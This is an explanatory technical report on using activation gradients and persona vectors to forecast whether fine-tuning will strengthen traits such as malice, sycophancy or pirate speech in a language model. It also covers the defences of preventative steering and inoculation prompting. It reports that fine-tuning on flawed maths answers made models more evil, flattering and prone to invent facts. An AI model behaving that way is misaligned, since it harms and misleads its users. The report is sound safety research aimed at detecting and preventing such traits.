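# Activation gradients as a test of which directions training strengthens or weakens in a language model

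## Activations, directions and gradients in a language model

An activation gradient is a vector that describes how a language model's error on a piece of text would change if one of the model's internal states shifted slightly. Training software computes these vectors to adjust the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. Some researchers also use them to predict the effects of training. For example, if a direction among the internal states represents flattery, comparing the gradient with that direction may show whether training on the text will make the model more or less flattering. The fullest study of this idea is *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026), which mainly uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available chat model with about seven billion weights.

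### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of network whose structure *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in a way that suits this report. The model first looks up a vector for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of blocks (28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), each consisting of an attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network, the MLP. A final matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalising function turns the scores into probabilities.

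A layer never replaces the vector it receives. It reads the vector through a matrix multiplication, computes something from it, and adds the result back. Writing h for the vector at one token position, each block performs two additions:

h ← h + attention output

h ← h + MLP output

The residual stream is a running sum at each token position, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. "Activation" can mean any value a network computes internally, but the relevant activations here are residual-stream vectors, each at a given layer and token position.

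The MLP processes each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and in these models only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at the last word of a question can therefore carry information about the whole question, and changing the vector at one position can alter the predictions at that position and every later one.

### The loss and its gradient

Training needs a measure of error, and for language models the usual one is the next-token cross-entropy loss. At each position, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and take the negative of its logarithm. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms), while a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The loss on a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂, … is the sum:

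L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Researchers differ over which positions to include in the sum. Grant and colleagues sum over every token in the conversation, including the user's question, while OpenAI's fine-tuning service counts only the response tokens.

Backpropagation computes which way to move each weight to lower the loss, for all the weights in one backward pass. A forward pass first runs the text through the model and stores the intermediate vectors. The backward pass then starts from the loss, whose derivative with respect to each vocabulary score is the token's predicted probability, minus one if that token is the one that came next. The chain rule carries this derivative back through the final matrix to the last residual-stream vector, then through block 28, block 27 and the earlier blocks in turn. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, the gradient at a layer's input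 has two parts, one that arrives unchanged along the stream and one that comes back through the layer's own computation. At each weight matrix, the software multiplies the gradient at the matrix's output by the input the matrix received to get the gradient for those weights.

The software therefore has to compute a gradient for the activations before it can compute one for the weights. The activation gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual-stream vector at a given layer and token position, and it has as many numbers as that vector. It points in the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the loss fastest. Its negative, the descent direction, is the direction the activation would move if gradient descent acted on it directly. If the descent direction has a component of 0.2 along a unit vector, shifting the activation by 0.01 along that vector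 would lower the loss by about 0.002.

In ordinary training, the optimiser changes the weights and doesn't shift activations directly. An activation changes only because the updated weights compute a different vector the next time the model processes the text. Any forecast from activation gradients therefore has to account for how weight updates change activations.

### Why a trait might have a direction

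The forecast also needs a direction to compare the gradient with, and the structure of the residual stream gives some reason to expect that useful ones exist. An earlier layer can record a quantity by adding a multiple of a fixed vector to the stream, and a later layer can recover it by taking a dot product with a fixed vector. No single coordinate is special, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space together with every matrix that touches it would not change the model's behavior. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate in two language models, found features in low-rank subspaces of the stream (each spanned by a few directions), which later layers read.

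A concept as broad as malice may not lie along a single direction. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons writing to it, so different pieces of information have to share dimensions, and a direction that tracks malice may well track other things too.

More direct evidence comes from steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes and observing what changes. *Persona vectors* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes steering models toward several character traits. Adding the "evil" vector made the models discuss unethical acts, adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter users, and adding the hallucination vector made them invent facts.

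A persona vector is the mean activation on responses that show a trait minus the mean on responses that do not. Grant and colleagues, who follow the same procedure, give the details for "evil". The model answers each of a set of questions under two different system prompts, a system prompt being the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One begins "You are an evil assistant." and continues with one of five instructions that spell out the trait. The other reads "You are a helpful assistant." A judge model, which is a second language model with a written rubric, then gives both answers a trait score from 0 to 100. The researchers keep the pair only if the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50. For each answer that survives, they average the activations over the response tokens, separately at every layer. Averaging again over answers and subtracting gives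 one vector per layer:

v = mean activation on trait answers − mean activation on contrasting answers

Both sets of answers respond to the same questions, so most of the subject matter should cancel in the subtraction. The trait remains, along with anything else that differs systematically between the two sets, such as tone or length. The averages leave out the prompt tokens, but attention can still carry information from the prompt into the activations on the response tokens.

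The contrasting prompt affects what the vector means. For pirate speech, one of the harmless traits in the study, that prompt includes the instruction "Always speak in plain, standard English," so the vector points from deliberately plain English toward pirate dialect. The "evil" vector points from the model's ordinary helpful manner toward malice.

The filter matters too, as Grant and colleagues found with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model gave 1,000 answers under the "evil" prompts. Nearly all were explicit refusals, and the judge rated none of them evil. The direction computed from those answers separated refusals from normal replies, and steering with it produced incoherent text. The researchers then ran Qwen3-4B on 759 pairs of answers written by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and took the difference of means of Qwen3-4B's activations. Steering with this second vector did bring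 out the trait. A vector labelled "evil" can therefore measure something else, which is a reason to check any persona vector by steering before relying on its gradient.

### Fine-tuning and two defences

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, which is expensive for large models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the cheaper method that Grant and colleagues use, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

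W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than both d and k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 64 means training about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues also multiply the correction by a constant, α/r. Grant and colleagues set r to 64 and α to 128, and apply adapters to all the linear layers inside the blocks.

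In LoRA, gradients still pass backward through the frozen matrices, so the activation gradient exists at every layer, whether or not the weights there can change. The adapter matrix B starts at zero, so the adapters have no effect at first. A gradient measured on the original model is therefore the same one that the first training step will use on the same text.

Pirate speech is a convenient example of a trait that a model might pick up in fine-tuning. To build the dataset, Grant and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer 4,680 harmless questions under a system prompt that asked for pirate talk, then deleted the system prompt. Each training example therefore pairs an ordinary question with an answer in pirate dialect, but contains no instruction to use it. Undefended training means fine-tuning on this data unchanged, and one would expect it to produce a model that talks like a pirate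 without being asked. Suppose a developer wants the model to learn from the content of these answers but keep writing plain English. Two methods aim to do this by supplying the unwanted trait during training.

Preventative steering, which Anthropic introduced, adds the trait's persona vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards:

h′ = h + εv

The number ε is the steering strength. In their main experiments, Grant and colleagues, who call the method positive preventative steering, set ε to 2 and add the vector at every token position, but only at the output of the 20th block. The vector stays frozen while the adapters are trained. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine. Its explanation is that fitting pirate data would ordinarily require the weights to move the activations toward pirate speech, and if the added vector has already moved them, less of that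 shift has to come from the weights.

Inoculation prompting does something similar with a prompt. The developer adds to the training examples a prompt that asks for the trait, leaves the answers unchanged, and drops the prompt after training. Two groups proposed it in the same month, in separate papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) put the request in the user's message, while Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put it in the system prompt. For the pirate data, Grant and colleagues pick one of three such prompts at random for each training example and place it before the first user message. One of the three begins "Always speak like a stereotypical pirate."

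Tan and colleagues give the example of a dataset of maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Adding the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." during training is meant to let the model learn to write in capitals but not in Spanish. They suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

These defences are useful for testing the gradient diagnostic because they change only the forward pass. The starting weights and the pirate answers are the same with or without an added vector, or with or without a request for pirate talk. If the activation gradient forecasts what a model will learn, its differences between these conditions should match the differences in how the trained models later behave.

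### The forecasting question

Given a dataset and a direction, can one tell before training whether the model will end up with more of that direction?

Reading the training data is probably enough to predict that a model will learn pirate speech, but it works less well for other traits. Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned models on maths problems with mistaken answers and found that the models became more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination, which few people would predict from reading the data. The effect of training also depends on the state of the model. A model that already talks like a pirate has little left to learn from pirate answers, and someone who reads only the text can't tell whether it already does. The activation gradient depends on the text, the current weights and anything the developer has added to the forward pass, so in principle it can reflect all three.

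"More of a direction" can mean that the trained model's activations lie further along v on average, or that its responses show more of the trait. Grant and colleagues mostly report the trait in responses. Each trained model answers 20 open-ended questions ten times, and a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the responses for the trait. The two measures may disagree because a persona vector is only an estimate of whatever produces the behaviour.

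The proposed forecast is the push along the direction, which is the component of the descent direction along v. A positive (amplifying) push is toward more of the direction, and a negative (attenuating) push is toward less of it. Grant and colleagues express the push as a gradient cosine, which compares the descent direction with v regardless of their lengths. Computing it takes a forward and a backward pass over a few hundred training sequences and changes no weights. This saves little in their own experiments, where a defended fine-tuning run on the "evil" data takes about 15 minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor and a developer could simply train the model and check the result. The forecast would be much more useful before a long or expensive run, provided it is accurate for such runs.

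## Computing the projection and reading its sign

The choice of loss, token positions and averaging method can change the size of the measured push along a direction, and sometimes its sign.

### The procedure

1. Choose the data. The sequences should come from the dataset that the run will use, in the same chat format. Grant and colleagues use the first 200 sequences for their main measurements. On the "evil" data, the first 100 alone gave the same gradient cosine to four decimal places, so a few hundred seem to be enough for a dataset this uniform.

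2. Choose the loss, which should be the one that the training run will minimise.

3. Choose the layer and the vector. The vector has to come from the same layer of the same model as the gradient. Grant and colleagues measure at the output of the steered block, the 20th of 28, and in other models they use the block at the same relative depth (the 26th of 36 in Qwen3-4B). Some software numbers the blocks from zero and some counts the initial token vectors as layer zero, so "layer 20" can mean the 20th block or the 21st.

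4. Run each sequence forward and backward through the model, and store the activation gradient at the chosen layer. Training software normally discards these gradients after using them, so the developer has to tell it to keep them. If the training run will include a steering vector or an extra prompt, the forward pass should include it too.

5. Take the negative of the gradient at each position, compute its cosine with the vector, and average over positions.

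6. Repeat the comparison with random vectors, to see what size of average an arbitrary direction would give.

Writing hₜ for the residual-stream vector at position t and v for the chosen direction, the cosine at one position is:

Cₜ = cos(−∂L/∂hₜ, v) = −(∂L/∂hₜ · v) / (‖∂L/∂hₜ‖ ‖v‖)

The double bars denote a vector's length. The gradient cosine is the average of Cₜ over positions. Grant and colleagues leave prompt positions out of this average, although their loss includes the prompt tokens.

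Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so the minus sign in the formula makes a positive value mean that training pushes to amplify v. Backpropagation returns ∂L/∂hₜ without the minus sign, so projecting that raw gradient onto v gives the opposite sign and, if read the same way, the opposite forecast. This mistake is easy to make when comparing results. The first version of *Shifting the Gradient* took the cosine with the raw gradient, so negative values meant amplification in its plots, while the revised version uses the formula above. The sign also depends on the order of subtraction in the persona vector, which must point from the contrasting answers to the trait answers.

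### Three ways to combine the positions

The gradient cosine gives every position equal weight, however long or short the gradient is there. There are two obvious alternatives. One can add up the dot products without dividing by any lengths, or average the descent directions first and then take a single cosine. With gₜ for the descent direction −∂L/∂hₜ and T for the number of positions, the three measures are:

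gradient cosine = (1/T) Σₜ cos(gₜ, v)

summed projection = Σₜ gₜ · v

cosine of the averaged gradient = cos((1/T) Σₜ gₜ, v)

The gradient cosine and the summed projection can have opposite signs. Suppose activations have two dimensions, v = (1, 0), and a sequence has two positions with descent directions (0.1, 0) and (−0.3, 0.4). The cosines at the two positions are +1 and −0.6, so the gradient cosine, which is their mean, is +0.2, an amplifying push. The dot products are +0.1 and −0.3, so the summed projection is −0.2, an attenuating push. The averaged descent direction is (−0.1, 0.2), and its cosine with v is about −0.45.

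The conflict arises because the descent direction (0.1, 0) is only a fifth as long as (−0.3, 0.4). The loss depends much less on the activation at the position with the shorter vector, but the gradient cosine gives both positions equal weight. The summed projection and the cosine of the averaged gradient can't differ in sign if they cover the same positions, because the dot product of the averaged gradient with v is the summed projection divided by T.

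The summed projection has the most direct interpretation. If one adds εv to the activation at every position, as preventative steering does, the chain rule gives:

dL/dε = −Σₜ gₜ · v

In the example, adding 0.01v at both positions would raise the loss by about 0.002. Adding a small multiple of v and rerunning the forward pass shows whether the loss moves as predicted, which can catch sign errors. Grant and colleagues compared the two calculations for 44 combinations of steering vector, dataset and prompt. The median relative error was at most 2.4% in each group of curves, and they attribute this error to the spacing of the steering strengths they tested.

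Even so, they use the gradient cosine as their main statistic, describing it as an empirical proxy for the sign of the slope. Across the same 44 combinations, the cosine changed sign at a steering strength within 0.41 of the strength that minimized average loss on non-prompt tokens, with a median gap of 0.18. The cosine therefore seems to be a reasonable proxy when the push is clearly positive or negative, but a poor one when the push is close to zero.

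A few very surprising tokens can dominate the summed projection, which may make it an erratic forecast on a small sample. A measure that gives every position equal weight avoids this problem, but it matches training less closely, because a weight update adds up contributions from all positions and longer gradients contribute more. It would be sensible to report both measures, and to look at the individual tokens if the two differ in sign.

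The sizes of the two cosines aren't comparable either. Averaging the gradients first cancels much of what differs between tokens, so the remaining vector can have a far larger cosine with v. In an idealised case, suppose each of 300 positions has a descent direction of length 1, with a component of 0.01 along v and the rest pointing in an unrelated direction each time. The gradient cosine is 0.01. In the average, the unrelated parts shrink to a length of about 1/√300, or 0.058, and the cosine rises to about 0.17. For pirate speech, Grant and colleagues report a cosine of 0.19 for the averaged gradient on Qwen3-4B and an ordinary gradient cosine of 0.023 on Qwen2.5-7B. Much of that difference could come from the method of averaging, so we can't conclude that the push was eight times stronger in Qwen3-4B.

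### Judging the size of a cosine

Most gradient cosines in the study are small. On the "evil" data without any defence, the cosine between the descent direction and the "evil" vector is 0.0122. This is an angle of about 89.3 degrees, which is almost perpendicular, so it is reasonable to question whether such a small value is meaningful.

The cosine between a random vector and a fixed direction is a useful baseline. In d dimensions, it averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, provided the random vector favours no direction. If the axes are rotated so that the fixed direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the random vector, scaled to unit length. The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, so each averages 1/d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this derivation for vectors of 384 dimensions,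 where the typical cosine is 0.051. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 3,584 dimensions, so the typical cosine there is 0.017.

A cosine of 0.0122 at a single token would be unremarkable. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of text embeddings, uses three times the typical size of a cosine between random vectors as its threshold for significance, because about 99.7% of random pairs fall below it. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that threshold would be 0.05.

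The gradient cosine, however, is an average over thousands of tokens, and the spread of an average can be much smaller. Let m be the mean of the descent directions after scaling each to length 1. The gradient cosine is the dot product of m with v (also scaled to length 1), so across random choices of v its typical size is:

‖m‖ / √d

The value of ‖m‖ depends on how similar the gradients are at different positions. It is 1 if they all point the same way, in which case averaging does not help, and about 1/√T if their directions are unrelated. With 200 sequences of 100 tokens each, T is 20,000, so in the unrelated case the typical size for a random vector falls from 0.017 to about 0.0001. Real gradients lie somewhere in between, and a developer can compute ‖m‖ from the gradients already stored. If it were 0.1, random vectors would typically give 0.0017, and a gradient cosine of 0.0122 would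 be about seven times that.

Grant and colleagues make the comparison empirically, with a Gaussian random vector in place of the persona vector. Without a defence, its gradient cosine on the "evil" data is near zero. But one random vector isn't enough to tell how much the cosine varies between random vectors. Testing a thousand more would take little extra compute, because each needs only dot products with gradients that the backward pass has already produced.

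The standard error across sequences measures only how much the average for this particular v would change on another sample of the data. Even an arbitrary direction might have a small but very repeatable average, because the gradients share a component that happens to align slightly with it.

Random vectors are also a lenient comparison. The 1/√d rule assumes that at least one of the two vectors is equally likely to point in any direction. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives a similar rule for vectors whose coordinates average zero, and applies it to embeddings only after removing their shared component. Gradients and persona vectors come from the same network and may both be concentrated in a small part of the residual stream. In that case, even a persona vector for an irrelevant trait could have a larger cosine with the gradient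 than a random vector. A stricter test would use persona vectors for unrelated traits, or vectors computed after shuffling the labels on the trait and contrasting answers.

A small cosine can matter for training as well as for statistics. Suppose again that 20,000 descent directions of length 1 each have a component of 0.01 along v and otherwise point in unrelated directions. Their sum has a component of 200 along v, while the unrelated parts mostly cancel and leave a remainder about 141 long. The component along v makes up only one ten-thousandth of the squared length at each token, but it is the largest part of the sum. Real gradients share other components too, and weight updates don't simply add activation gradients together, so this example only illustrates why consistency across tokens can matter more than size at any one token.

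### What depends on the choice of geometry

The dot product of the activation gradient with a displacement in activation space is a directional derivative, which gives the change in the loss from moving the activations by that displacement. A persona vector is a displacement because it is the difference between two mean activations, so its dot product with the gradient can be read this way.

Multiplying each component of a gradient by the matching component of a displacement and adding the results gives the same total in any units, provided both use the same ones. In the same way, a shopping bill is the same whether flour is priced and listed by the gram or by the kilogram. The cosine between the gradient and the displacement would change with the units, because it depends on an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

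The two-position example shows how much this can matter. Suppose we subtract 4/3 of the second activation coordinate from the first and adjust the rest of the network so that its outputs stay exactly the same. The vector v is still (1, 0), but the descent directions become (0.1, 0.133) and (−0.3, 0), and their cosines with v become +0.6 and −1.

| Measure | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
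|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Summed projection | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Cosine of the averaged gradient | −0.45 | −0.83 |

The network behaves identically in both cases, but the gradient cosine has changed sign. The cosine of the averaged gradient has changed only in size, and the summed projection has not changed.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) argues that training doesn't determine which inner product is the right one for a model's final layer. The model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that token. Multiplying every token's vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A, leaves all the scores unchanged. The training loss depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it is the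 same for every choice of A. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the more general claim that this is a family of hypotheses, which differ over which representations count as the same.

The choice of coordinates is more constrained in the middle of the network. Models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rescale the residual vector by its Euclidean length before each layer uses it, so most changes of coordinates would alter the calculation. Rotations can leave it unchanged, and they preserve cosines. The Euclidean cosine is therefore less arbitrary at layer 20 than the final-layer argument alone suggests, but it is still an assumption that these angles correspond to anything about concepts.

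The distinction matters more when the direction comes from a probe. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from the activations. Its score is the dot product of a weight vector w with an activation. Like a gradient, w is a list of coefficients that converts activations into a number. The dot product of a gradient with w therefore multiplies one list of coefficients by another, and the result can change sign under a change of coordinates, even without any averaging. Projecting onto w assumes that the model would raise the probe's score by moving its activations along w, although many other movements would raise it too.

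Park and colleagues distinguish the vector that measures a concept from the vector that, when added to an activation, changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone. These two vectors generally differ. Park and colleagues relate them through a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. For example, a text can be in English or French regardless of whether it is about a man or a woman. They estimate this inner product from the vectors the model uses to score its vocabulary, and test it on LLaMA-2. They also point out that an ordinary probe can pick up accidental correlations. If the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, a probe for French might partly detect men. Someone who has only a probe should therefore steer with w to check whether it produces the trait, or compute a difference of means instead.

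*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score responses for use in training), measures both an angle and a derivative. It calculates the cosine of the angle between a concept's direction and the weight vector that produces the reward. It also calculates the derivative, which is the slope of the reward as one adds the concept to the activations. For agreement in the reward model Skywork, the cosine is 0.340 and the slope is about 1.0. The slope depends on the length of the weight vector as well as the angle, so a developer could not tell from the cosine alone how much reward the model gives for agreement.

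### How the loss changes the reading

For a single question and answer, computing the loss on all tokens instead of only the response changes the gradients at positions in the question but not in the answer, because activations in the answer don't affect the model's predictions of the question. In a longer conversation, it can also change the gradients in an early answer, because the loss then includes the model's errors in predicting the user's next message.

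For the undefended "evil" run, Grant and colleagues measured a gradient cosine of 0.0122 with the loss on all tokens and 0.0117 with the loss on response tokens only. The small difference presumably comes from positions outside the answers, such as tokens in the user's turn. The choice of loss could matter more for a projection summed over every position, especially if the questions are long and the answers short.

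Reinforcement learning changes the reading much more. In policy-gradient methods, the model writes several responses to a question, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Each response i has an advantage Aᵢ, which is its reward minus a baseline such as the average reward for that question. The loss, up to a constant factor, is:

L = Σᵢ Aᵢ Lᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on response i. Backpropagation treats the advantage as a constant, so the advantage multiplies the whole activation gradient for that response. A response that scores above average therefore has the same push as in fine-tuning, scaled by its advantage, while the push reverses for a response that scores below average because its advantage is negative.

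Suppose a flattering response has a summed projection of +0.2 along a flattery vector, and a blunt response has −0.2. Fine-tuning on both would give no net push along the vector. If the reward is 1 for flattery and 0 for bluntness, the baseline is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Both responses then contribute +0.1, because making the blunt response less likely also moves the model toward flattery. If the rewards are swapped, both contribute −0.1. The text is the same in both cases, so a reader who didn't know the rewards could not tell which way training pushes the model.

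There is a general rule behind this example. Let s be the summed projection for a response, computed from the loss on its own tokens, and suppose the model samples responses from its current probabilities. Over all possible responses, s averages zero. This is because the probabilities always sum to 1, so a shift along v that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely. If R is the reward and the baseline does not depend on the particular response, the expected push is:

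E[A s] = Cov(R, s)

The push is amplifying when the responses made more likely by a shift along v also tend to earn higher rewards. Equivalently, the push is the rate at which expected reward would rise as steering along v begins.

The gradient cosine is a poor summary here because, unlike the summed projection, it discards the size of each response's advantage. Multiplying a gradient by an advantage changes its length and possibly its sign, but the cosine does not depend on length. A response that scores slightly below average would count as much as one that scores far below it, and a response with an advantage of exactly zero has a zero gradient, so its cosine is undefined.

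Many reinforcement-learning algorithms also limit how far each update can move the model and penalize drift from the starting model. Neither affects the first update, because the model has not yet moved, but both can change the push later. The developer has to sample and score responses before measuring anything. Because the sampled responses change as the model learns, a reading from the start of training may become outdated sooner than one from a fixed dataset. Grant and colleagues measured only fine-tuning on fixed data, so this account of reinforcement learning is based on the algebra, not on their experiments.

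## From a push on activations to a change in weights

Training changes activations only by changing the weights. Every token passes through the same weights, so an update that reduces the loss at one token also shifts the activations at others. Anyone who treats a positive push as a forecast assumes that activations move roughly the way their own gradients point. In an appendix, Grant and colleagues derive the conditions under which this holds, but no transformer meets them exactly.

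### How a weight update moves an activation

Collect all N weights of the model into one long vector θ. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes it by:

Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ

The Jacobian Jₜ is the matrix of derivatives of the activation hₜ with respect to the weights. It has a row for each of the d numbers in hₜ and a column for each weight, so an entry gives the movement of one coordinate of the activation per unit change in one weight. For a small step:

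Δhₜ ≈ Jₜ Δθ

The columns for weights after the chosen layer are all zero, because those weights have no influence on hₜ. The remaining weights affect the loss only through the activations at the chosen layer, but they do so at every position. By the chain rule, their gradient is a sum over positions s:

∂L/∂θ = Σₛ Jₛᵀ ∂L/∂hₛ

Putting the three lines together, and writing gₛ for the descent direction −∂L/∂hₛ, gives:

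Δhₜ ≈ −η Σₛ Jₜ Jₛᵀ ∂L/∂hₛ = η Σₛ Jₜ Jₛᵀ gₛ

The sum runs over every token in the training batch, which in the main runs of Grant and colleagues holds 32 sequences.

If the batch had a single position and JJᵀ were a multiple of the identity matrix, the activation would move exactly along its own descent direction, and the push would have the right sign for any v.

Suppose the first condition holds and the second does not. Let v = (1, 0), and suppose that weight changes which raise one coordinate of the activation tend to raise the other too, so that JJᵀ has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. A descent direction of (0.1, −1) has a small amplifying push of +0.1, but the activation moves away from v, by η(−0.8, −0.91). This happens because lowering the second coordinate reduces the loss far more than raising the first, and weight changes that lower the second tend to lower the first too.

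When only one position contributes, the movement as a whole is downhill, because its dot product with g is η times the squared length of Jᵀg, which can't be negative. Its component along a particular v may still be uphill, and once other positions contribute, the whole movement may be too.

A more faithful forecast is possible. Jₜᵀv is the gradient of the projection v·hₜ with respect to the weights, so the change in that projection is, for a small step:

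v·Δhₜ ≈ −η (∂(v·hₜ)/∂θ) · (∂L/∂θ)

A developer could compute this with a second backward pass that starts from the projection instead of the loss. The result would account for the shared weights, which the activation gradient leaves out.

Neither calculation covers the weights after the chosen layer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, eight blocks follow the 20th, and training also changes them. Those blocks could in principle make the model more malicious by responding more strongly to unchanged activations.

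### One linear layer

The interaction between positions is easiest to see in a single linear layer, h = Wx, where x is the layer's input at one position. The gradient for W is the sum over positions of ∂L/∂hₛ times xₛᵀ, so one step of gradient descent changes the output by:

Δhₜ = −η Σₛ (xₛ·xₜ) ∂L/∂hₛ = η Σₛ (xₛ·xₜ) gₛ

This is the general formula with JₜJₛᵀ equal to (xₜ·xₛ) times the identity. This matrix does not rotate the descent directions, but the change at each token is a mixture of them, weighted by how similar the inputs are.

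Take two tokens whose inputs have length 1 and an inner product of 0.8. The push along v is +1 at the first token and −2 at the second. The first activation moves along v by η(1 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2)) = −0.6η, against its own push. The second moves by η(0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−2)) = −1.2η. With other inner products the result would be different:

| Inner product of the inputs | Movement of first token | Movement of second token |
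|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0η | −2.0η |
| 0.3 | +0.4η | −1.7η |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.5η |
| 0.8 | −0.6η | −1.2η |
| 1 | −1.0η | −1.0η |

Each token follows its own push if the inputs are unrelated, but both tokens move by the summed projection, −1, if the inputs are identical. The gradient cosine is less helpful in this example. If one descent direction points exactly along v and the other exactly against it, their cosines with v are +1 and −1 and average to zero, even though the two movements add up to a net movement away from v in every row of the table.

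The last matrix in each MLP behaves like this layer, because its output goes straight into the residual stream. Updates to earlier matrices affect the chosen activation through further layers, which can change the direction as well as mix the positions.

### Carrying over to new prompts

A forecast about a trained model usually concerns prompts that were not in the training data. For a new input x, the same layer gives:

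Δh = η Σₛ (xₛ·x) gₛ

The update has no effect on an input that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. When a new input resembles some training tokens more than others, those tokens contribute more to its change, which can therefore differ from the changes on the training data. For example, if the new input has inner products of 0.8 with the first token above and 0.3 with the second, it moves by η(0.8 − 0.6) = +0.2η, toward v, although both training tokens moved away from v.

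*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives a similar result for a model's predictions. After one small step on a training example, the change in the log-probabilities for another input is approximately a product of three factors. One depends on the model's current probabilities for the other input, another depends on its error on the training example, and the third is a matrix that compares the two inputs. This matrix, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is the product of the Jacobians of the vocabulary scores at the two inputs, just as JₜJₛᵀ is the product of the Jacobians of the activations.

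Ren and Sutherland illustrate the effect with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability the network assigns to "4" for other images of 4s. It also raises that probability for similar-looking digits, such as 9s, and barely changes the predictions for images that look different. In a language model, the same comparison applies to every pair of tokens. Ren and Sutherland suggest this could explain some hallucinations, since a model that has learned a phrase as part of the answer to one question may use it in answering another.

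Some of Grant and colleagues' results fit this account. When they placed a random factual sentence before each "evil" training question and left it out of the test, the models kept 97% of the undefended trait score on average. The training and test inputs were presumably still similar enough for the update to carry over. After training with either defence, much of the remaining malice disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training. Neither result measures how similar the inputs were, so both are only loosely connected to the formula.

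### What LoRA changes

With LoRA, the layer computes h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx. Because B starts at zero, A has no influence on the loss at the first step and its gradient is zero. B does have a gradient, and its update moves the output by:

Δhₜ = η (α/r)² Σₛ (Axₛ·Axₜ) gₛ

The descent directions are the same as before, but the layer now compares inputs after multiplying them by A. At the start of training, A contains random numbers, so this multiplication is a random projection, here to 64 dimensions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such projections approximately preserve inner products if they keep enough dimensions.

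The approximation is tolerable at this rank. If A has Gaussian entries and preserves squared lengths on average, the first token in the worked example moves by −0.6η, give or take about 0.18η, ignoring the constant (α/r)². The projection would almost never reverse the direction of this movement. If the inner product of two inputs is close to the crossover at 0.5, the movement could be in either direction.

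Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use the lemma to explain why LoRA can work nearly as well as full fine-tuning. They prove that, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on small batches) and a large enough rank, LoRA leaves the comparisons between inputs almost unchanged. In their proof sketch, B starts at zero, as in Grant and colleagues' adapters, but in their formal definition, A starts at zero. The difference matters when applying the result to a projection, because if A were the zero factor, the inputs would keep their exact inner products and the random matrix would act on the descent directions instead. Activations could then move only within the 64 dimensions that B spans, and the component along v would be a noisy version of the push.

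The simple formula applies only to the first step. Once B is no longer zero, A receives a gradient too, and the comparison between inputs starts to depend on what the model has learned.

### What Adam changes

Most language-model training uses Adam or a close variant instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of how large that gradient usually is. At the first step the estimate comes from the current gradient alone, so the ratio is the gradient's sign, +1 or −1, and every weight with a gradient well above rounding error moves by the full learning rate. Malladi and colleagues explain that Adam stays close to this sign-only rule early in training if the learning rate is small. They also fine-tuned with the sign-only rule itself and got accuracy comparable to Adam's.

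This rescaling can reverse the movement along a direction even with one token and one linear layer. Let v = (1, 1, 1) and the descent direction be (0.9, −0.1, −0.1). Their dot product is +0.7, an amplifying push, and gradient descent would move the activation toward v. Under the sign-only rule, the activation moves in proportion to (+1, −1, −1), the signs of the descent direction. The dot product of this movement with v is negative because the first coordinate, which had the largest gradient, now counts no more than each of the other two.

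A push along a persona vector may come from small contributions in many coordinates or from large ones in a few. The rescaling should preserve the first kind of push better if the small contributions mostly share a sign. A developer can check this in advance by replacing the weight gradient with its signs in the second-backward-pass formula above.

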